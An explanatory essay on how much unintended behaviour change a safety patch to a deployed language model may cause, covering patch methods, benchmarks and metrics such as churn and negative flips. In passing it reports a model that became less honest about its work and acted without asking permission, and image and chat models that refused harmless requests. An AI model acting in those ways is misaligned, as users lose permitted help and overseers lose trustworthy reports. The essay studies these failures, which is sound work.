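# How much unintended behaviour change a safety patch to a deployed AI model may cause

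## What a safety patch is and why its side effects need a limit

A safety patch is a targeted change that a developer makes to an AI model already in use, to correct a known unsafe behaviour without waiting for the next major release. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) records an example of such behaviour in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model normally declines to help with weapons, but it will explain how to silence a pistol if the user asks for "common tools and everyday materials". After a patch, it should decline that request but still tell people how to quiet a lawnmower with the same household materials. Doing both is difficult because the two requests share much of their wording, so a change to one answer can easily affect the other.

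The old model is the model before the fix, and the patched model is the model after it. The patch's target is the set of inputs on which it should change behaviour, here the pistol request and its rewordings. Collateral change is any change the patch causes outside the target. A change budget is the most collateral change a patch may cause and still be released to users, measured for a stated kind of change on a stated set of inputs.

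Training a new version instead of patching costs more and takes longer. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of a less toxic version of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, at about 96 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.7 hours for its own patch for the same fault. This somewhat understates the work behind the patch, which learns from the outputs of the less toxic version, so somebody has to train that version first. The paper's premise that major releases come once or twice a year is also out of date, since OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to its GPT-4o model within about a year.

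Faster releases shorten the wait, but a new version can bring new faults. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become less lazy but also less honest with users about what it had done, and more likely to push ahead on tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release. A cancellation keeps users on an older model for longer, and any known fault in that model still needs a fix.

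### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The model's weights are numbers set during training, billions of them in a large model, and they stay the same from one request to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results that the layers compute for a particular request. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute next-token probabilities, which are how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

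The two common ways to pick a token are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same request should get the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. Anyone counting side effects needs to know which method is in use. For example, suppose the old model, asked about the lawnmower, gives 60% to a token that opens a helpful answer and 40% to one that opens a refusal (a reply that declines to help). If a patch moves these figures to 52% and 48%, the answer under greedy decoding stays the same, but refusals under sampling rise from 40 in a hundred to 48. A further shift of three points would turn every answer under greedy decoding into a refusal.

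### Four kinds of fix

A steering vector changes a model's activations but not its weights. To build one, a developer typically runs the model on requests that it refuses and on requests that it answers, averages the activations at some layer for each group, and takes the difference. The result is a direction, *v*, associated with refusal. While the patched model processes a request, the software replaces the activation *h* at that layer with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. Canesse and colleagues note that strengthening such a direction can make the model refuse even harmless requests. The developer can restore the old model at once by no longer adding the vector.

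Unlearning changes a model's weights to remove knowledge or an ability, such as the steps for culturing a dangerous pathogen. The developer trains the model further on two datasets, aiming to lower its performance on the forget set and keep it steady on the retain set. This usually changes a great many weights, and developers ordinarily reverse it by restoring a saved copy of the old ones.

A knowledge edit changes a single association in a model, such as the phone number it gives for a poisons helpline. Developers usually find a few layers that matter most for recalling the fact and calculate a small change to the weights in those layers, so that the model gives the new number when asked about the helpline. A developer who saves the change can undo the edit by subtracting it.

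A fine-tune is further training on the wanted behaviour, and it may alter every weight in the model. OpenAI describes two steps for the models in ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers written by people or by other models. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. A developer can also store the whole weight change as a separate object. *TRACE* (2026) applies this to models that lost some of their original safeguards when customers fine-tuned them. The provider trains one patch, *φ*, for each base model and adds it to any customer's weights, *θ*, so the deployed model has weights *θ* + *φ*. Subtracting *φ* removes the patch. Without a stored difference, the developer has to restore a saved copy of the earlier model, which can be slow in a large service. In April 2025,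 when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, the return to the previous version took around 24 hours.

OpenAI made a quicker interim fix the night before that rollback began. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation.

### The comparison with software

The patch made by Arif and colleagues is a learned prefix. It goes at the front of the input, like a system prompt, but is made of numbers found by training instead of words. It has 50 "virtual tokens", each a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama-2-7B. That makes 204,800 numbers in total, equal to 0.003% of the model's parameters. The patch file takes up 4.71 megabytes, against roughly 13 gigabytes for the model. The idea comes from software engineering, where a vendor that learns of a security hole sends customers a small file to close it without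 a new release.

Training the prefix requires written answers from a safer reference model, but not its weights. Arif and colleagues first adjust the prefix until the old model tends to reproduce those answers. They then adjust it further using pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, to make the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one. The old model's weights stay fixed throughout.

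They tried the method on three faults. For toxic language, they had models continue sentence openings that tend to draw abusive text, 25 times each. The share of openings with at least one toxic continuation fell from 99.2% to 12.5% in Llama-2-7B and from 98.3% to 45.8% in Llama-3-8B. A written instruction to generate safe responses reduced it only to 83.1% and 89.1%, respectively. For gender bias, the share of Llama-2-7B's sentences containing words like "he" or "she" fell from 29% to 1%. For harmful requests, they sent 320 requests from HarmBench, a public collection, to three models that complied too readily. The models gave unsafe answers to between 68% and 70% of the requests before patching and to none afterward.

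That last result is weaker than it looks because every request in the test was harmful, as was every request in a further round with three jailbreaking methods (ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards). A model that refused everything, including harmless requests, would have scored just as well. The only other thing Arif and colleagues measured for this patch was perplexity, which gauges how improbable a text is according to a second model and is a rough check on fluency. It rose about fourfold, from 2.3 to 9.0 for Gemma2-9B. The rise may only reflect the difference in text between refusals and compliant answers, but it doesn't show whether the patched model still helps people who ask for something harmless.

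A safety patch is much like a software patch in how it is delivered and removed. Removing the prefix restores the old model exactly. The two differ in how well their effects can be contained. In an ordinary program, the code that handles file uploads is a separate block, and an engineer can list the other parts that depend on it. Software patches do cause surprises, but someone can generally trace the path from the change to the surprise. A language model has no such modules. The same weights contribute to answers about pistols and answers about lawnmowers, and a learned prefix sits in front of every input, whatever its subject.

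A small patch can therefore have large effects in unexpected areas. Arif and colleagues also applied their toxicity patch to Aya-23-8B, a multilingual open model, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Its score fell from 76.6% to 65.5% on world religions and from 66% to 52% on computer security, though neither subject is obviously related to abusive language. With the same recipe, Llama-3-8B lost half a point on world religions and nothing on computer security. Arif and colleagues link the loss to how far the patch had suppressed toxicity in Aya-23, which gave toxic continuations to only 1.7% of openings after the patch. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model out of three. The patch was 50 virtual tokens each time, so its size did not predict the loss.

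These patches also don't combine the way software patches usually do. Arif and colleagues found that a toxicity prefix alone reduced the share of openings that drew at least one toxic continuation to 43%. When they averaged it with a bias prefix, the share went back up to 100%.

Even a single plain-English instruction can change behaviour it was not meant to affect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that the company added to the system prompt of its programming assistant in April 2026 to make replies shorter. Anthropic had found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing. After the release, it ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it. The instruction was not a safety patch, and Anthropic says it hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt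 changes. If anything, this makes testing a patch harder, because its side effects can depend on what else the developer has changed.

### The four parts of a change budget

A usable limit on side effects names the kind of change that counts, the inputs on which the developer will count it, the old model as the point of comparison, and a number. For the pistol patch it might run as follows: out of 1,000 harmless questions about tools, noise and firearms that the old model answers, the patched model may refuse at most ten. (The ten is only for illustration.) In symbols, the patch may go out if

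$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(M(x),\, M^{+}(x)\big) \le b$$

where *D* is the set of inputs, *M* the old model, *M*⁺ the patched model, and *b* the number, here 0.01. The rule *d* compares the two models' behaviour on one input. In this example it gives 1 if the old model answered and the patched model refuses, and 0 otherwise. Other rules count any difference between the two answers, or measure the distance between the two sets of next-token probabilities.

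A limit that leaves out any of the four no longer restricts much. One of them is the kind of change, and the samples that Arif and colleagues print from their bias patch illustrate why it matters. Vicuna-7B has to continue two openings, one about a friend who likes the colour gray and one about a friend who likes collecting. The patched model continues both with the same description, word for word, of someone sociable who enjoys travelling. The pronouns are neutral and the text reads well enough, so the patch succeeds when scored on gendered words. Two samples prove little, and both openings lie inside the patch's target, but a developer who counted only gendered words, or only refusals, would miss this sort of change inside or outside the target.

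The choice of inputs matters as much. Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods and found that scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, could stay nearly the same while the patched models began refusing harmless requests close to the target. Meeting a 1% limit on exam questions therefore doesn't guarantee meeting the same limit on those nearby requests.

Measuring a patch's side effects requires running the old and patched models on the same questions. If the patched model refuses two of ten harmless questions, the patch may have caused both refusals, or the old model may have already refused the same two.

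The developer has to set the limit before looking at the results. Arif and colleagues report that Aya-23's overall score on a selection of MMLU subjects fell from 50.8% to 43.6% after patching, yet their table caption describes performance as one that "remains similar". A loss of seven points may be acceptable in return for so large a drop in toxicity, but without a limit set in advance, a developer could call any loss "similar".

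A limit of zero would block nearly every fix and leave the unsafe behaviour in place. Without any limit, a patch could change too much other behaviour. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) describes how Google tuned an image generator to avoid, among other things, violent and sexually explicit pictures. Over time the model became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some entirely innocuous prompts, and Google paused its generation of images of people. The tuning was part of the original product, not strictly a patch, but a patch that teaches a model to refuse can overshoot in the same way.

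A developer who tests a patch only on the failure it fixes cannot see this happening. Canesse and colleagues test each patch on 30 prompts: the original harmful request, 19 variants of it such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless requests that resemble it in structure or reuse its alarming words. They report the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts not refused as separate scores. A model that refuses everything gets 100% on the first score and 0% on the second, so it would fail any limit on lost answers. Tested only on the original request, it would look identical to a precise repair. The refusal patch of Arif and colleagues has a perfect record on 320 harmful requests, which could come from either a precise repair or a model that refuses everything.

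## Which changes count as collateral

Suppose the pistol patch works, and its developer runs the old and patched models on a few thousand requests. Some answers will differ, and not all for the same reason. The examples in this table are invented.

| Effect | What the patched model does | Collateral? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended change | Refuses the pistol request | No |
| Required generalisation | Refuses it misspelled or in French | No |
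| Neutral change | Answers the lawnmower question in a list instead of a paragraph | Yes |
| Harm | Refuses the lawnmower question | Yes |
| Accidental improvement | Corrects an old mistake about mower blades | Yes |

Collateral change therefore includes more than damage. A developer can still choose a rule *d* for the budget that limits only harm, or one that allows more neutral change than harm. Required generalisation is part of the target, so a patch that lacks it has failed even if it changes nothing else.

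Sorting changes into intended and collateral only works if the developer writes down which behaviours the patch is meant to change before testing it. Otherwise, a developer who finds that the patched model now refuses questions about hunting rifles can decide that the patch was meant to block them all along.

### When a fix spreads too little

Knowledge edits give the clearest cases of required generalisation, because one can often list what follows from a fact. If a model learns that the footballer Lionel Messi has moved from Paris to Miami, its answers about his league and country of residence should change, but its answer about his date of birth should not. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the implied changes ripple effects and build RippleEdits, a benchmark of several thousand edits with test questions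 drawn from the public database Wikidata.

One of their edits gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Four kinds of question test whether the model also updates facts that follow from the edit. It should name Prince as Nicholas's sibling, give the professions of Prince's siblings, list the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (who is Prince), and list the same siblings when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson". Two more kinds test whether facts that the edit shouldn't affect stay the same. The model should still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister and still identify his mother correctly.

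Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods, counting only edits that had succeeded and questions that the unedited model had answered correctly. Average scores ranged from 38% to 66%. Scores were especially low for popular subjects, which have more facts attached to them. With ROME, one of the three methods, GPT-J passed 53.8% of the tests of logical consequences for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

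Of 200 questions that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA failed after editing with ROME, the model gave its old answer to only 20.5%. It gave a non-answer such as "unknown" to 45%, and a wrong name or unrelated text to the rest. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", scored 29 points higher than ROME on the same model.

Newer methods have not solved this. *SUIT* (2025) reports a test of 100 edits to popular subjects with AlphaEdit, which restricts each edit to avoid changing a stored collection of other facts. The edited model correctly answered every question that used an alias, but only 21% of those about logical consequences and none of those that chained two relations, such as asking for the siblings of a record label's founder.

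In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) listed, for each edit, neighbouring facts that should change and neighbouring facts that should stay the same. Averaged over five editing methods on GPT-J, 62.5% of the facts that should change did so correctly, while 64.7% of those that should stay the same went from right to wrong. Methods that correctly changed more of the first group did not always damage more of the second. AlphaEdit did better than ROME on the facts that should change (66.8% against 60.5%) and worse on those that should stay the same, but GLAME had the best figures on both, with 68.2% changed correctly and 54.5% damaged.

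A change budget that limits every changed answer near an edit would favour the method whose edits spread least, even when related answers should change too. For example, a model patched to correct the number of a poisons helpline might give the new number when a user asks for it, but the old one when a school nurse asks for a leaflet. The budget would count the leaflet as unchanged behaviour, although the old number would make it the most dangerous output in the test.

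The term "ripple effects" can mislead, since some researchers use it to mean the opposite. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) applies it to unintended changes, both to other facts about the same subject and to seemingly unrelated facts with similar internal representations. RippleEdits would mostly miss changes to the unrelated facts. As Cohen and colleagues point out, it does not check whether editing the capital of France alters the population of Poland.

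Sometimes nobody can say what should follow from an edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of telling a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. The edit does not settle whether both are American, both Canadian, or both something else. In a more ordinary case, telling a model that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street leaves open where the prime minister does live. Even when an edit clearly should change another belief, it may be hard to say by how much. For example, learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but the right size of the change is unclear.

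Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small model on artificial text for which they could calculate the right degree of belief in every related fact. After edits, the model's probabilities consistently differed from those values. No such calculation exists for a commercial chatbot, so its developer has to list the consequences the patch must produce and the facts it must not change, and accept that some answers will be on neither list.

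### Old model, correct answer or retrained model

A developer needs a baseline to judge whether a change is a harm or an improvement. The old model is the easiest baseline because its responses can be compared with the new model's on any request, without an answer key. But a corrected mistake and a new one both count simply as differences from the old model.

Comparing responses with the correct answer separates the two, but some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no correct answer. An accuracy score can also hide many of the changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave questions from the US medical licensing exam to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the answers differed. So between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions went from right to wrong, and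 others may have gone from wrong to right, offsetting some of the loss.

The third possibility is to compare the patched model with one retrained without the problem. This makes most sense for unlearning, where removing data should weaken the model somewhat. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) took a classifier that sorts pictures into 100 categories, deleted half of its training pictures of couches and trained a fresh model on the rest. The retrained model recognised 49.6% of couches in new pictures. A developer who compared an unlearned model with the old one would blame the unlearning method for any loss caused by training on fewer couches. Dolgova and Stich count damage as collateral forgetting only if retraining would have avoided it.

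The loss of accuracy was concentrated on pictures similar to the deleted ones. Gradient ascent, a common method that runs training in reverse on the data to be forgotten, left overall accuracy on new pictures at 69.6%, against 72.1% for the retrained model, but accuracy on new pictures of couches fell to 31.0%. Influence Unlearning, which estimates how the deleted examples shaped the weights and tries to undo it, came within 0.6 points of the retrained model overall but scored only 32.0% on couches.

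A simpler model shows why. In linear regression, the prediction for an example with features *x* is the dot product of *x* with the weights. Each step of gradient ascent on a deleted example *x_f* moves the weights along *x_f*, so the prediction for a retained example *x_q* moves in proportion to the overlap between the two. Squaring the error squares the overlap. Dolgova and Stich prove that, to a close approximation with plenty of data,

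$$\text{extra error on } x_q \approx c\,\sigma^2\,\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2$$

where *σ*² is the noise in the data and *c* depends on the deleted example and on the number and size of the steps. If all examples have length 1, one with an overlap of 0.9 suffers nine times as much extra error as one with an overlap of 0.3.

The choice of reference can reverse the verdict on a method. Dolgova and Stich also tried ordinary further training on the remaining pictures. The resulting model recognised 58.6% of new couches, which is nine points more than the retrained model and, judged by correct answers, the best couch score of any method they tested. But it also recognised 79.0% of the deleted pictures, compared with 47.4% for the retrained model, so it had not forgotten enough.

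The pattern also held for a small transformer reading house numbers, so it is not limited to one model design, and language models are transformers too. The proofs, however, cover only linear and logistic regression. The pattern is a good reason to look for damage near a patch's target and to distrust an average, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how large the damage would be in a chatbot. A picture of a couch has one label, and the experimenters knew exactly which pictures to delete, whereas knowledge of how to silence a pistol may be spread over thousands of documents that also teach metalwork.

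A retrained model is also an impractical reference for most safety patches. Retraining took about 26 minutes in this experiment, but developers patch large language models because retraining them is expensive. Even in the experiment, the retrained model's couch score varied, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points over five runs. And for a patch that teaches a model to refuse, there may be no data whose removal would have produced the desired model. The old model is the workable baseline, and where correct answers exist, evaluators can use them to sort the differences.

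### The case for counting every change

A developer can use the old model as the baseline without counting every departure from it as a harm. One argument for counting them all is that people and software have adapted to the old model's behaviour, so an unannounced change breaks what they built around it, even when the new behaviour is just as good.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) count changes from one wrong answer to another as collateral, though earlier work had treated them as harmless. They argue that a user may have learned to cope with a model's usual mistakes, so different mistakes can be a nuisance. That is plausible, but their experiments compare models and do not measure effects on users.

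In 2019, Bansal and colleagues studied teams in which a person decides whether to follow an AI's advice. They found that an update that made the AI more accurate could make the team less accurate. Suppose the old model gets 20 cases in 100 wrong, all of a kind that the user has learned to spot and correct, so the team gets all 100 right. The new model gets only ten wrong, but in cases where the user has learned to trust it, so the team now gets 90 right. This is a strong argument for limiting negative flips, which are inputs that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. It does not show that neutral changes do harm, because the damage comes from the ten new errors.

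The premise about unannounced change has better support. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked people to match historical photographs using one of two face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021, without telling them which they had or when it changed. They also had ten regular users of a photo-identification site keep diaries for two weeks while switching between an old and a new model. People had trouble noticing the updates, even though the updates affected their behaviour and performance, and they formed conflicting theories about what had changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which users often went on trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and in which simply telling them about an update helped to repair trust after a failure. Part of the harm therefore comes from not announcing the change, and a developer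 can reduce it by publishing a note. A note won't fix a program that can no longer read the model's output, but it does help an engineer find the cause.

The conclusion goes too far, partly because users already live with some variation. When Chen and colleagues asked the same version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Anything built on that model already had to tolerate this much variation. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers differed, which is well above that level.

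The old behaviour may also have been bad. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 inside a standard question-answering program that searched Wikipedia and expected replies in a fixed format. The March version sometimes found the right answer but ignored the format, so the program returned an error. The program gave exactly the right answer to 1.2% of questions with the March version and 37.8% with the June version. More than 80% of the final answers changed, so a developer who counted each change toward the limit on unintended changes would have had grounds to block the update.

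A reasonable compromise is to give neutral change its own limit, looser than the limit on harm. The limit on neutral change should be tighter for outputs that other software reads, because a changed format is much more likely to cause problems for a program than for a person.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. A study by Chen and colleagues, which compared two versions of the model, seemed to confirm this. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) soon published a rebuttal, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* Both versions were regular releases rather than patches, but the dispute is relevant here because it was about what should count as a loss.

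The programming test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site that checks submitted code automatically. Chen and colleagues asked for "the code only" and submitted each reply unedited. The share that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version wrapped its code in marks that format it in a chat window but are not valid Python. In the rebuttal, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct, so an attempt to be more helpful had counted against the model. Chen and colleagues' revised paper includes that check. With the extra text removed, the pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

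The marks were harmless or even useful to someone reading the reply in a chat window, but they were a serious fault for a company whose software ran the replies directly. Such a company couldn't benefit from the better code until an engineer removed the marks. Chen and colleagues regard the format change as a failure because the prompt had asked for code alone. That seems right, but the 10% figure on its own looks like a loss of programming ability rather than a failure to follow an instruction. A developer would need to record both the 42-point loss in usable replies and the 18-point gain in correct code.

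The other dispute concerned prime numbers. Chen and colleagues first tested the model on 500 numbers, all prime. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and concluded that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, the model had swapped one bad guess for another without losing any ability. That would be a neutral change in the classification above, even though it looked dramatic on a test containing only primes.

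Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March model's 84.0% is hard to reconcile with always answering "prime", which would score 50%. But Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with any factor below 30, so that a model could not succeed by looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would be expected to score about 84%. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 relied on the last digit, and Chen and colleagues found its reasoning mostly sound in eight replies that they read closely, but the score is consistent with either method.

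Both sides agree that the June version had stopped showing its working when asked. The average reply to the prime-number questions shrank from 638 characters to about four. Another test, which asked how many "happy numbers" (defined by repeatedly adding up the squares of a number's digits) lie in a given range, suggests how much this mattered. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%, when it didn't. That fits the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor draw between what a model can do and what it does in response to a given prompt. In a talk that October, they said "slightly different prompts" were "needed to elicit capability."

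Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the distinction is less useful to a customer whose prompt has stopped working, and that drift in a model's behaviour can break products and users' working habits. Willison (2023), a software developer who doubted that GPT-4 had declined, thought the lack of release notes "may be the biggest story here".

Release notes would also have helped with a change that neither side could classify. Given 100 sensitive questions that it was not supposed to answer, GPT-4 answered 21 in March and five in June. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. Over the same period, the share of public-opinion survey questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. Asked whether the United States would become less important in the world, it gave a view in March but replied in June that it had no personal opinions. The drop was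 intended if OpenAI meant to stop the model giving opinions, but it was a very large collateral change if OpenAI meant only to block harmful requests.

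## Measuring how much behaviour has changed

The rule *d* in a change budget can compare the two models' answers, their correctness against an answer key, or their next-token probabilities. These options can give very different figures for the same patch.

### Churn

Churn is the share of inputs on which two models give different answers:

$$\text{churn} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[M(x) \neq M^{+}(x)\big]$$

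The symbol **1**[ ] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, defined churn for classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories. Their example is a classifier with 90% accuracy and a replacement with 91%. The two figures show that the replacement is one point better, but they leave open how many answers changed:

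| | Best case | In between | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before, wrong after | 0% | 4% | 9% |
| Wrong before, right after | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Change in accuracy | +1 point | +1 point | +1 point |
| Churn | 1% | 9% | 19% |

Churn is 19% in the worst case because the old model makes mistakes on 10% of inputs and the new one on 9%, and the two sets of mistakes may not overlap. Churn includes both the inputs the new model fixes and those it newly gets wrong, but these offset each other when accuracy is measured. Cormier and colleagues call the offsetting changes unnecessary churn, which accounts for 18 of the 19 points in the worst case.

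People affected by a changed answer may care little that the model's average accuracy has not fallen. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender whose updated model is more accurate on average but rejects applicants the old model would have approved.

Unnecessary churn also makes an improvement harder to verify. A developer can run both models on a very large number of unlabelled inputs and pay people to judge only those where the answers differ. In the best case above, every difference is a win for the new model, and ten judgements are enough to show that it is better. In the worst case, only 10 of every 19 differences are wins, just over half, so the developer needs almost 1,000 judgements. Churn makes it harder to check a patch for harm too, because a small net loss is hard to detect among many changes that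 cancel out.

A small change in behaviour can be hard to detect even with a fixed test set. Cormier and colleagues describe a change that affects 0.1% of inputs. On a test set of 10,000 examples, it alters only ten answers, and at least nine of those would have to be improvements for the result to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

Churn works less well for chatbots than for classifiers, because two models rarely write the same long reply word for word. Churn on the raw text would be close to 100% after almost any patch. The developer first has to sort replies into categories, such as answers and refusals, and then count the inputs whose replies changed category.

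### Negative flips

Negative flips go from right to wrong, and positive flips from wrong to right. If *y* is the correct answer, the negative flip rate is

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[M(x) = y \text{ and } M^{+}(x) \neq y\big]$$

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the measure for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They compared two copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would turn 5.2% of all answers from right to wrong without improving accuracy. Moving from AlexNet, an early network, to the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced negative flips on about 3% of images. They also found negative flips when they started training the new model from the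 old model's weights, which is how developers usually make a fine-tuned patch.

The formula above divides by all inputs, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides only by the inputs that the old model got right. If the old model is right 80% of the time and a patch turns correct answers into wrong ones on 4% of all inputs, the rate is 4% by the first method and 5% by the second. If the old model is right only 40% of the time, the rates are 4% and 10%. Anyone setting a limit therefore has to state the denominator. Dividing by the old model's correct answers seems better for a change budget, because it gives the share of working behaviour that the patch broke.

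Another drawback of dividing by all inputs is that the resulting rate can never exceed the new model's error rate, as *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) points out. A patched model that gets 96% of a test right will therefore always meet a 5% limit on negative flips, no matter which answers the patch broke.

Neither version measures how many of the remaining errors are already familiar to users. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) therefore proposes a second score, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. In the earlier example, an update cut the advice system's errors from 20 cases in 100 to ten, all in cases where users had learned to trust it. The negative flip rate is 10% of all cases, or 12.5% of those the old model got right. The second score is zero, because the old model made none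 of the ten remaining errors.

Echterhoff and colleagues applied this measure to language models by fine-tuning Llama 1 and its successor, Llama 2, for the same tasks and comparing the results. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, accuracy barely moved, from 72.7% to 72.9%, yet 10.3% of all questions went from right to wrong. About the same share must have gone from wrong to right. When Phi 1 was replaced by the much stronger Phi 1.5, accuracy rose from 32.4% to 69.8%, and only 2.5% of questions went from right to wrong. An update that barely changes accuracy can therefore introduce more new errors than one that changes it a great deal.

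For written summaries, which have no single correct answer, Echterhoff and colleagues scored both models' texts by word overlap with a human-written summary and counted a negative flip whenever the newer model scored lower. The average score rose slightly from Llama 1 to Llama 2, from 32.1 to 32.3, but 49% of the summaries scored worse. That count includes trivial drops, so they also measured the drops' average size. A developer who uses this method for a patch should set the smallest drop that counts as a negative flip, or half of all replies may appear to have got worse.

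These comparisons involve whole new models, and most patches change much less. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the negative flip rate to a filter that makes a model decline questions it cannot answer, which is closer to a safety patch. A negative flip in this case is a correct answer that the filter blocks.

### Why accuracy can stay the same while answers change

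Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six ways of doing this on seven sets of questions. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another, which they left out, would raise the figure for multiple-choice tests by roughly 20% to 40%, for example from 10% of answers to between 12% and 14%.

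It is not obvious why the gains and losses should nearly cancel. A capable model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and if a wrong answer to a four-option question changes at random, it has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

The explanation is the answer margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two options. Compression shifts all the probabilities slightly, which is enough to swap the order of two options that are nearly equal. On MMLU, the average margin for Llama-2-70B was 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers were therefore more likely to change, and after one form of 4-bit compression, the model changed 13.2% of them but only 5.0% of its right answers.

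Suppose the old model gets 60 questions in 100 right. The new model gets 5.0% of those wrong, or 3.0 questions. It also changes 13.2% of the 40 wrong answers, or 5.3 questions, and if a third of these become right, it gains 1.8. Accuracy falls by just over one point, although more than eight answers have changed. Dutta and colleagues found that more than a third usually become right, because the options are not equally likely, which makes the fall in accuracy even smaller.

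Margins explain broken answers better on multiple-choice tests than on other tasks. Sheng and Lu compared pairs of questions that the old model had answered correctly. The new model got one question in each pair wrong and the other right. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the old model had been less confident about the broken answer in 74% to 84% of pairs, depending on the update. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the figure was 44% to 64%, where 50% would be chance. The programming results are rough because they rest on only 10 to 17 negative flips per update. Still, a developer can't assume that a patch will break only the answers the old model was unsure of.

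Dutta and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade longer replies, in conversations, on a ten-point scale. Llama-2-70B's score fell from 7.4 to 7.0 after the same 4-bit compression. Reading the replies themselves, they found that the compressed model's were more rambling and often didn't follow instructions, such as a request to begin a story with a given sentence. They acknowledge that this reading was subjective, and that flips are only a warning sign and may or may not lead to worse results in use.

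### KL divergence and total variation

Churn can miss a shift in a model's probabilities. In the lawnmower example, a patch that cuts the chance of a helpful opening, as opposed to a refusal, from 60% to 52% causes no churn under greedy decoding. Two standard measures can detect the shift. If *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the probabilities that the old and patched models give to token *v*,

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v} |p(v) - q(v)|, \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

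Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. It runs from 0, for identical models, to 1, for models that never choose the same token. Here eight percentage points have moved, so TV is 0.08.

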